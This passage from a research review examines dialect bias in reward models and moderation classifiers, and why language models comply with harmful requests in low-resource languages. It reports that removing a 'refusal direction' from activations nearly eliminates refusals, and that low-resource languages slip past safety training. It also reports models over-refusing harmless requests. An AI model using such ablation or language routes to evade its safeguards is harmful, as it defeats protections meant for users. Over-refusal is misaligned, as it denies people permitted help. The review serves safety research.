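Other evidence suggests that the effect is not general. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, on 16 models. They used three classification tasks and nine wordings of each prompt to separate the effect of the persona from that of the task and phrasing. Some personas increased false refusals in some models, but the effect shrank as models became more capable, and they conclude that earlier work had overestimated it. Goel and colleagues likewise found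 almost no difference in refusals when people in distress stated a marginalised identity. The result for Gemma-3 therefore shows that stating an identity can lead to worse service, but other models may show no such effect. The smaller persona effect in more capable models also suggests that these models can have larger gaps between targets without having larger gaps between users.

### Dialect bias in reward models

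Dialect could affect a chatbot during training, through the reward model that scores its answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They then converted the prompts and answers into African American English, using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, and tested the models again.

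A reward model's accuracy is how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. All 17 reward models tested were less accurate in African American English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, so the number of wrong choices rose by nearly a fifth.

The mistakes could push a chatbot toward answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. When a user asked in standard English for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model correctly preferred a refusal. In the African American English version, the same model preferred an answer that gave out the number. Another user asked where to have a sick dog put down, and only the answers differed in dialect. A different reward model preferred a sympathetic reply in standard English but a refusal in African American English.

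These errors could weaken protection, because a reward model that sometimes scores a leak above a refusal trains the chatbot to leak. If that happens more often with African American English, the chatbot will learn to refuse less reliably when requests are in that dialect. But this can only happen if such requests appear in the chatbot's training, and Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the data used to train reward models. If the chatbot's own training prompts contain equally little, the main problem will be too little training on the dialect, rather than incorrect rewards. The study tested reward models but did not train chatbots with them, so the size of any effect on refusals is unknown.

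The reward models also gave higher scores to answers in standard English, even when the user had written in African American English. Training a chatbot on these scores would steer it towards replying in standard English. That affects how the chatbot addresses speakers of the dialect more than whether it protects them, and some may prefer standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

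It is less clear that reward models penalise the dialect itself. All 17 models scored standard English higher than text converted to African American English by rules. On about 2,400 pairs that people had written or translated, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. Speakers had rated some of the rule-based conversions only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been penalising unnatural text. However, the human-written pairs were mostly social-media posts with no prompt, which reward models do not normally score.

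More recent results are just as mixed. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores to the same content in standard English and African American English, but every model's preference varied with the type of task. One reward model built on Llama favoured standard English before instruction tuning and African American English afterwards. On average, words found only in African American English scored higher than words found only in standard English. Reward models clearly react to dialect, but too inconsistently to predict which dialect they would push a chatbot to favour.

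Reward models can also be biased about social groups. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) compared reward models' scores with people's views on controversial topics. The scores matched the views of several demographic groups poorly, and the models could reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting a model to take a particular group's perspective was not enough to fix this. A chatbot trained on such scores might be more likely to repeat stereotypes about some groups than others, leaving those groups less protected, but the study did not test this.

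### Moderation classifiers

The evidence of bias against African American English is stronger for moderation classifiers, which label text as toxic or acceptable. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. That year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter data sets and found a bias against the dialect in every one.

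Other groups have had similar problems. The review describes a test by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes in which a popular toxicity-scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. It also cites a 2018 finding that a group's name can become a false sign of toxicity when it appears too often in abusive training examples. If Llama-3.1-8B's safety data mentioned Jewish people mostly in attacks, the same mechanism might explain why the model refused so many harmless prompts about them, but nobody outside the company can easily check this.

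These studies examined social media classifiers, mostly before developers began placing similar filters around chatbots, so they do not show how current filters behave. If a chatbot's filter has the same bias, it could block a harmless message in African American English that the chatbot itself would have answered. Testing the chatbot alone, as in the Gemma-3 test, would not reveal the problem.

Classifiers can also affect what a chatbot learns, because developers use them to filter its training text. Haq and Saldías cite work by Deas and colleagues showing that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English. The dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the major collections they examined. A model trained on so little of the dialect has less chance to learn what speakers mean, whether or not their requests are harmful.

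Some of the bias comes from the people who label the data. The review cites a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate abuse of Black people as less toxic and text in African American English as more toxic. A classifier trained on such labels would let through more of the abuse and block more text in African American English.

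## Why a model can recognise harm in a language and still comply

A chatbot may give a harmful answer in Swahili for one of two reasons. Its internal activations may not distinguish the request from a harmless one, perhaps because it learned from too little Swahili text. Or the activations may mark the request as harmful, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. The answer looks the same either way, but the first problem requires more training in Swahili, while the second may only require a lower refusal threshold.

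Aziz and colleagues studied the internals of three open models and concluded that most of their failures in low-resource languages occur because the models don't act on a harm signal, rather than because they lack one. There is good evidence that some such signal exists in these languages. It is less clear that the signal represents harm itself, and strengthening it does not always make the models refuse.

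### Finding a direction for harm

At each layer, a language model represents the last token of a prompt (a word or piece of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers. To find the harmfulness direction, Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then took the difference between the averages:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{H} - \mu_{N}}{\lVert \mu_{H} - \mu_{N}\rVert_2}$$

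Here $\mu_H$ is the average for harmful requests and $\mu_N$ the average for harmless ones. Dividing by the length of the difference gives $v$ a length of 1. If $h(x)$ is the list for request $x$, its harmfulness score is its position along that direction:

$$s(x) = h(x)^\top v$$

They calculated $v$ from ten high-resource languages together and used it unchanged on the other languages. To test whether the direction affects refusal, they removed it from the model's activations or added more of it:

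$$\text{removal: } h \leftarrow h - v\,v^\top h \qquad\qquad \text{addition: } h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much of the direction to add. Removing the direction at a middle layer reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B, and to below 15% in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The direction therefore influences refusal as well as predicting which requests are harmful.

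A model can detect harm in a request without refusing it. Suppose, for example, that a model gives each request a harm score and refuses any request that scores above 4. In each language, the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2, but every score in language B is 3 points lower than in language A.

| | Language A | Language B | Language B after adding 3 |
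|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmful requests | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Average score, harmless requests | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Chance that a harmful request outscores a harmless one | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests refused | 84% | 31% | 84% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0.02% | 2% |

The third row gives the AUC, a standard measure of how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It is 50% when the scores carry no information. The AUC is the same in both languages, but the model refuses far fewer harmful requests in language B. Lowering the refusal threshold there from 4 to 1 would remove this difference.

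### Refusals and scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues grouped the 23 languages in their version of PolyRefuse by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. The six low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

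| Model | Harmful refused, high (%) | Harmful refused, medium (%) | Harmful refused, low (%) | Harmless refused, high (%) | Harmless refused, low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 1.1 | 9.8 |

Harmfulness scores still separated harmful from harmless requests in languages where the models mostly failed to refuse. AUC was far above chance in every language and above 85% in most. In all three models, however, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Adding the direction to Qwen restored many refusals in low-resource languages, but reaching the highest refusal rate required a larger $\lambda$ than in high-resource languages. These results fit the worked example.

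In the example, lower scores make refusals of harmless requests rarer, but in the real models these refusals became more common. Part of the increase may be labelling error. A human check found that GPT-4o mini, the judge, had labelled about 7% of non-refusals as refusals. Without Yoruba, the models refused 6.5% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so most of those refusals could be the judge's mistakes. In Yoruba, Gemma refused 30.4% of harmless requests and Qwen refused even more. Labelling error is too rare to explain these rates, and lower scores can't explain them either.

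### What the scores cannot settle

The direction might track topic as well as harm. PolyRefuse's harmless requests are everyday instructions, and a request about bombs differs from one about recipes in much more than harmfulness. A model could separate the two by recognising a few Amharic nouns, without detecting harm. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers had written or edited. After calibration on one harmful and one harmless example, the best classifiers averaged about 90% accuracy across harmful and harmless prompts for Qwen and Gemma, and 71% for Llama. But the harmless prompts again came from PolyRefuse, so the topics still differed.

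If adding the refusal direction restores refusals in a language, the model can still refuse in that language once the signal is strong enough. This doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm, since adding such a direction in English makes models refuse harmless requests too, as Arditi and colleagues found in 2024.

Even a strong signal does not always make a model refuse. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to every harmful prompt in the Indonesian test, refusal rose from 6.0% to 71.5% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 92.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 62.4% in Llama. Qwen still failed to refuse more than a quarter of the prompts, and Llama more than a third.

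The study's proposed repair, which uses a classifier to decide which prompts receive the added direction, worked even less well in Amharic. The classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts to Qwen, but 52.1% of all the harmful Amharic prompts were flagged, received the added direction and still got no refusal. The study counts garbled answers as non-refusals, so some of these cases may reflect Qwen's poor Amharic rather than compliance.

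The three models are also small by current standards, at 7 to 9 billion parameters. They are dense, which means they use all their parameters for every token, while many larger models use only some of them.

### Is the direction the same in every language?

Aziz and colleagues' method builds on *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025). They introduced PolyRefuse, which then covered 14 languages. They calculated a direction in much the same way as Aziz and colleagues, but called it a refusal direction. Removing the English direction made models comply with most harmful requests in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more.

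The title limits the claim to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses reliably. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma-2-9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, where the model did not already refuse reliably.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The English direction therefore has an effect even in poorly protected languages but does not fully restore refusal, which agrees with the failures that Aziz and colleagues found.

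Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik were much less useful. Removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance almost unchanged at 6% and reduced compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%, although removing a refusal direction should increase it. A plausible reason is that the model almost never refuses in Bashkir, so there is little refusal signal to extract. These results come from one model. Ivanova checked the machine translations through Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than with native speakers, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones.

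Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. This appears to contradict Aziz and colleagues, who measured separation differently. Wang and colleagues' silhouette score compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group, using all the dimensions of the activations. A score near 1 means tight, distant groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping ones. Suppose two groups lie three standard deviations apart in one direction, as in the worked example, and have the same spread in each of 1,000 dimensions. Their silhouette score is only about 0.002, but ranking points along that one direction still orders 98% of pairs correctly. Groups that overlap by Wang and colleagues' measure can therefore still be easy to separate by Aziz and colleagues'.

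The silhouette scores also predict refusal poorly in Wang and colleagues' own data. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

### Four African languages

A stronger challenge comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful requests, then wrote a version of each adapted to local culture. For English and each of these languages, the researchers subtracted the average activation for safe requests from the average for harmful ones. They then calculated how much of the English difference the other language reproduced:

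$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top\, r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}}^\top\, r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $r_{\text{en}}$ is the difference in English and $r_\ell$ the difference in language $\ell$. A value of 100% means that harmful requests in $\ell$ move as far along the English direction as harmful requests in English do, and a negative value means that those in $\ell$ move the opposite way. The table gives the results for literal translations at layer 16.

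| Language | Mistral (%) | Llama (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |

All but one of the twelve values are below 10%, and half are negative. The culturally adapted requests gave similar results.

A low positive value does not conflict with Aziz and colleagues' results. If the gap between harmful and harmless scores shrinks to a tenth and their spread shrinks by the same factor, the scores still separate the requests equally well. The negative values are harder to reconcile, because they mean that harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on average. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in Swahili and Amharic usually scored higher, including in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 15. Measuring at a neighbouring layer is unlikely to explain the change of sign.

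The difference may come from the prompts, since the two teams used different collections and only Oppong and colleagues had native speakers correct every translation. It could also come from calculating the direction from English alone rather than from ten languages. Applying both measures to the same prompts would help identify the cause.

Oppong and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the models recognised harm but that this recognition failed to trigger refusal, partly because literal and adapted requests differed from the average for safe requests in almost the same way, with cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. This is weak evidence of recognition, because subtracting the same average from both could make the differences look alike whether or not the model registered harm. Oppong and colleagues also did not test whether changing activations changed refusals, and they warn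 that the models split Amharic text into many small fragments, which could distort the measurements before any safety mechanism acts.

### Signals at the wrong angle

Ifebi and colleagues found evidence for both explanations in Minionese, depending on the language. They trained a simple classifier on the models' activations for each language and tested whether it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with nearly the same wording, which makes topic a less useful clue. The classifier's AUC was at least 85% in their first three tiers of languages, including Swahili, where the models often complied. For Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to chance in the late layers.

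Aziz and colleagues could separate harmful and harmless Yoruba requests, but they measured at a middle layer and used less closely matched prompts, so their finding may not conflict with the Yoruba result. A model might represent the topic of a Yoruba request in its earlier layers without ever representing whether the request is harmful.

Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the direction that carried harm in English and the direction that carried it in each of the other languages. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees even for the top tier, and about 85 to 90 degrees for the bottom one. The part of a signal that lies along the English direction is $\cos\theta$ of its full strength, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so half remains at 60 degrees and 9% at 85. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation, meaning that a harm signal exists but too little of it lies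 along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. This account agrees well with the low retained shares in the African study.

The angles are somewhat unreliable. Each classifier had several thousand adjustable weights but at most 770 requests to learn from, so its direction was partly noise. This noise pushes angles towards 90 degrees even when two languages share the same signal. Comparing classifiers trained on two halves of the English data would show how large this effect is.

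### Separating harm from refusal

The studies also disagree partly because a "harmfulness direction" may also measure refusal. In high-resource languages, models refuse nearly all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations for the two groups reflects both harmfulness and refusal. If the direction partly measures refusal, low scores in Yoruba may be another sign that the model is about to comply, rather than the reason it complies.

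Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the signals for harmfulness and refusal by comparing activations at two points in the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting after the request, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

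Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". A model can therefore become more likely to refuse a request without judging it more harmful.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) applied this distinction to Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that uses only some of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle layers, the harm directions in English and the Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The change that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to these directions and was largest in the final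 layers.

The harm signal was weaker in the Indian languages, with a length of 22 to 25 compared with 37.4 in English. Applied to these lengths and the cosine similarity, Oppong and colleagues' formula gives a retained share of roughly 53% to 60%, far above most of the results for African languages.

Kompella and Mahajan also provide some of the best evidence that a model can represent harm without acting on it. Adding the harm direction at every step of the answer turned 65% of harmful answers in the Indian languages into refusals, but made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful answers. If adding the harm direction had forced refusals regardless of the request, it should have made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

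However, Sarvam-30B was built for these languages, so the result may not apply to languages a model was barely trained on. The model also wrote its reasoning almost entirely in English script, which suggests it was working partly in English. That could explain why the harm directions were so similar.

Models may also differ in how closely they tie safety to language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into separate features. In late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the features that predicted harmful or safe answers overlapped with those that identified the language. In Gemma-2-9B, they stayed largely separate. Gemma's refusals also dropped least in low-resource languages in Aziz and colleagues' test, which would make sense if its safety features depend less on language. But this comparison covers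 only three models, and none of the eight languages in the autoencoder study was low-resource by Aziz and colleagues' definition.

### How far the Gaussian analogy goes

Language B in the worked example resembles the hard class in Xu and colleagues' two-Gaussian model. In both cases, a threshold that suits one group badly can raise that group's errors, even if the two kinds of input are as separable as before. But in the Gaussian model, adversarial training moves the threshold while the unaltered data stay in place. In the language models, the threshold seems to suit high-resource languages, while requests in other languages score lower.

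In the Gaussian model, moving the threshold to help one class hurts the other. Languages don't have to trade off this way. Harmful requests in Swahili and English belong to the same class, and a model that can identify the language could lower its threshold for Swahili without changing how it treats English.

The analogy fails most clearly on the cause. Xu and colleagues derived the moving threshold from the adversarial training objective, but no one has shown that adversarial training causes the lower harmfulness scores in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues studied released models, after their training was complete. The scores may already have been lower after pretraining because that data contained little text in those languages. To find out when the gap between languages appears or widens, researchers would have to score the same requests before and after safety fine-tuning, and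 again after adversarial training.

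## How remedies for image classifiers even out robustness

Most remedies for unequal robustness adjust how much each class counts in the adversarial training loss, how much the training attack may alter that class's images, or both. On CIFAR-10, the best recent methods raise robust accuracy on the worst class from about 21% to about 35% with little change in the average. Some earlier methods narrowed the gap largely by making the more robust classes less robust.

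### What simple reweighting costs

Benz and colleagues tried a simple rule that multiplies each class's loss by a weight, which starts at 1. After each pass through the training data, the weight rises by 0.05 if the class's accuracy is below average and falls by 0.05 if it is above.

Under attack, accuracy on cats, the most vulnerable class, went from more than 30 points below average to about 15 below. But it rose by only about 7 points, while average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from the lower average, and the other nine classes must have lost about 10 points each on average. A developer might accept that trade if the weak class were "pedestrian", but would be unlikely to accept it for cats.

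Fixed weights were no better, even in ordinary training. Giving cats 20 times the normal weight raised their accuracy only from 83.7% to 84.6%. A weight of 100 raised it to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%, presumably because the network labelled many other animals as cats.

### Fair Robust Learning

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), the method that Xu and colleagues proposed, starts from an adversarially trained network and steps in only when a class exceeds a tolerance. It handles clean error and boundary error separately, because a heavier weight on their sum could lower one and raise the other. For every class $i$ it requires

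$$R_{\text{clean}}(i) - \bar R_{\text{clean}} \le \tau_1, \qquad R_{\text{bndy}}(i) - \bar R_{\text{bndy}} \le \tau_2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average over all classes and the tolerances $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are 5 or 7 percentage points. The method measures these errors on 300 held-out images per class, then updates a penalty weight for each class and each kind of error. For clean error, the update is

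$$\phi_i \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \phi_i + \alpha\,[R_{\text{clean}}(i) - \bar R_{\text{clean}} - \tau_1]\bigr),$$

and the rule for boundary error has the same form. Training then continues with the new penalties, and the cycle repeats.

If cats, dogs and cars were the only classes, the clean errors that Xu and colleagues measured after adversarial training (34.8%, 26.9% and 6.1%) would average 22.6%. With a tolerance of 5 points and $\alpha = 0.05$, cats exceed the limit by 7.2 points, so their penalty rises from 0 to $0.05 \times 0.072 = 0.0036$. Dogs are 4.3 points above average, within the tolerance, and cars are below average, so both keep a penalty of zero. On boundary error, cats exceed the limit by 4.4 points and are again the only class penalized. The penalties keep growing while the violation lasts.

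Weights alone did little for boundary error. When Xu and colleagues gave the boundary error of deer up to 4.5 times the normal weight, it fell, but the clean error of deer rose. Training on larger alterations of deer images lowered boundary error without that side effect. FRL therefore has a second tool, which enlarges a class's perturbation limit $\epsilon_i$:

$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \epsilon_i \, \exp\bigl(\alpha\,[R_{\text{bndy}}(i) - \bar R_{\text{bndy}} - \tau_2]\bigr)$$

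The published formula leaves out the average $\bar R_{\text{bndy}}$. That is probably a mistake, because every class has a boundary error above 5%, so without the average the limit would grow for all of them. Xu and colleagues also capped the limit at 16/255, twice the size of the test attack.

Using both tools cut the worst class's robust error from 82.7% to 69.5%. Average robust error also fell, from 56.4% to 52.7%, but average clean error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%, and other teams later found a considerably larger rise. With the weights alone, the worst class's robust error fell to 73.3% and the average got slightly worse.

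### Group DRO and FAAL

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives up the average altogether and minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\bigl[\ell(\theta;\,x,y)\bigr]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. Training only on whichever group is worst at each moment can be unstable, so Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, shift the emphasis gradually. Each group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights sum to 1. At each step, the weights change according to

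$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta \ell_h}},$$

where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size. The network then takes an ordinary training step with each group's loss multiplied by its weight.

In an example with the same three classes, the weights start equal and the losses are the robust errors of 0.827 for cats, 0.664 for dogs and 0.343 for cars. With $\eta = 1$, the exponentials of these losses are 2.29, 1.94 and 1.41, which sum to 5.64. Dividing each by the sum gives new weights of 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25. If the losses never changed, ten such updates would give 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01. In real training, the extra weight should lower the loss on cats, which slows the shift.

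Group DRO stops working when a network memorises its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA photographs and tested them without any attack. Blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO fitted the training images almost perfectly, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test set. Once every loss is close to zero, changing the group weights has almost no effect. A strong penalty on large network parameters prevented memorisation, and group DRO then reached 86.7% on the worst group, against 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. Group DRO's average accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.5% against 95.8%.

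Small groups are easier to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. On a set of bird photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, brought group DRO to adversarial training, with classes as the groups. They argue that the unrestricted version is too pessimistic, so their method, FAAL, keeps the class weights near equality:

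$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q:\ \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,q)\le\tau}\ \sum_c q_c\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_c}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}\ \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the weights $q$ are from equal weights $U$. For each batch of images, FAAL runs the attack, measures how far each class is from being classified correctly, and finds the most damaging weights within the limit. It then uses those weights to update the network. It needs no held-out images because it computes new weights from each batch.

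Zhang and colleagues used a limit of $\tau = 0.5$ for CIFAR-10. In the three-class example, this limit gives weights of 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. With no limit, cats would get all the weight. The limit keeps every class in training because the divergence becomes infinite when any weight reaches zero.

### Different attack strengths for different classes

FRL trains on stronger attacks for classes with high boundary error. Wei, Wang and colleagues did the opposite in *CFA* (2023), which gives hard classes weaker training attacks. The limit for class $k$ is

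$$\epsilon_k = (\lambda + t_k)\,\epsilon,$$

where $t_k$ is the class's current robust accuracy on the training images and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a normal limit of 8/255, a class at 20% robust accuracy trains against alterations of up to 5.6/255, and a class at 70% against alterations of up to 9.6/255. CFA also averages the network's parameters over the course of training, leaving out versions that do too badly on their worst class.

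DAFA, from Lee and colleagues, gives hard classes more weight and stronger attacks during training, and takes most of that weight from the easier classes that resemble them. Every class starts with a weight of 1. Let $p_i(j)$ be the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ on attacked images of class $i$. For each pair of classes, the harder class $i$ gains $\lambda\, p_i(j)\, p_j(j)$ in weight and the easier class $j$ loses the same amount. The final weight multiplies both the class's loss on unaltered images and its perturbation limit. DAFA computes the weights once, after 70 passes through the data.

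Suppose the network gives attacked cats an average probability of 0.30 for "dog" and 0.05 for "car", and gives attacked dogs 0.04 for "car". Its average probability for the right answer is 0.30 on cats, 0.40 on dogs and 0.70 on cars. Considering only these three classes, with $\lambda = 1$, the weights are

- cat: $1 + 0.30\times0.40 + 0.05\times0.70 = 1.155$
- dog: $1 - 0.30\times0.40 + 0.04\times0.70 = 0.908$
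- car: $1 - 0.05\times0.70 - 0.04\times0.70 = 0.937$

Dogs get the lowest weight because cats are so often mistaken for them, even though dogs are harder to classify than cars. Group DRO would give dogs more weight than cars.

The reasoning is that moving a distant boundary hardly helps. Suppose class A lies at 0 on a line, class B at 3 and class C at −5, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with thresholds halfway between neighbours. Moving the threshold between A and B by 0.2 towards B cuts A's error by 2.2 percentage points. Moving the threshold between A and C, however far, could never cut it by more than 0.6 points. However, the first shift also raises B's error from 6.7% to 9.7%, and if B is already a hard class, it may become the new worst class.

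CFA weakens the training attack on hard classes and DAFA strengthens it, yet both improve the worst class. Lee and colleagues have some direct evidence for DAFA's approach. In a network trained to distinguish birds from cats, whichever class had the larger training perturbation did better, with and without an attack. But on CIFAR-10, DAFA gained less from its perturbation limits than from its loss weights. The limits alone raised worst-class robust accuracy from 21.3% to 23.6%, the weights alone raised it to 28.1%, and the two together raised it to 30.5%. CFA's overall score also includes the effect of averaging the parameters, so we can't tell from it whether weaker attacks on hard classes help.

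### Penalising particular confusions

In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the strongest results from 2025 or later among the published comparisons. They object to class weights because the worst class on the training images is not always the worst on new images. Fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL made class accuracies on the training images and new images agree less. The objection applies more to FAAL than to FRL, which sets its weights from held-out images.

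Their method starts from a confusion matrix $C$, in which $C_{ij}$ is the share of attacked images of class $j$ that the network labels $i$, with zeros for correct answers. Each column adds up to one class's robust error, so the largest column total is the worst-class error. Instead of pushing down that one column, the method adds a penalty on the spectral norm $\lVert C\rVert_2$, the matrix's largest singular value, which depends on all the entries. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

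$$\text{worst-class robust error} \ \le\ \nu\,\lVert C_{\text{train}}\rVert_2 + \text{a term for the network and the training set}.$$

The constant $\nu$ can be as large as the square root of the number of classes, or about 3.2 on CIFAR-10. In a million random ten-class matrices it never had to exceed 1.16, but the confusion matrices of real networks are not random. If all the errors came from one class and were spread evenly across the other nine, $\nu$ would have to be 3. The bound is therefore loosest in some of the most unequal cases, and the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

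Counts of mistakes do not change smoothly during training, so the method replaces each entry in the confusion matrix with a smooth loss, weighted by the entry's influence on the matrix's spectral norm. A mistake that belongs to a large pattern of confusion, such as cats taken for dogs, should then count for more than an isolated one. In effect, this reweights kinds of mistake instead of whole classes. Benz and colleagues had also tried a penalty built from the confusion matrix, but it either greatly reduced accuracy or hardly changed the imbalance.

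### Comparing the methods on CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues compared five remedies with the same type of network (ResNet18) and the same strong attack, starting from TRADES. Of the two methods not described above, worst-class adversarial training (WAT) adjusts class weights according to results on held-out images, and balance adversarial training (BAT) varies the strength and difficulty of the attack by class. The last column shows how much the other nine classes must have changed on average if the same class stayed worst.

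| Method | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst class (%) | Change in the other nine (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8 | 21.3 | – |
| FRL | 44.7 | 25.8 | −6.2 |
| BAT | 45.9 | 17.8 | −4.0 |
| WAT | 46.3 | 28.6 | −4.7 |
| CFA | 50.8 | 27.6 | +0.4 |
| DAFA | 49.1 | 30.5 | −1.9 |

With FRL, the other classes lost more robust accuracy than the worst class gained, much as with the simple reweighting of Benz and colleagues. BAT lowered robust accuracy on the worst class too, though it had the best clean accuracy in the comparison. CFA raised robust accuracy on the worst class by 6 points without lowering it on the others. DAFA raised it by 9 points but lowered it by about 2 points on each of the others.

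Jin and colleagues compared FAAL, their own confusion penalty and older methods. Their figures for the older methods match those Zhang and colleagues had published. They tested a PreAct-ResNet18 network against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

| Method | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst class (%) | Change in the other nine (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.1 | 20.7 | – |
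| WAT | 46.2 | 30.7 | −4.3 |
| CFA | 50.1 | 26.5 | +0.5 |
| FAAL | 48.5 | 33.6 | −2.1 |
| Confusion penalty | 49.7 | 34.9 | −0.8 |

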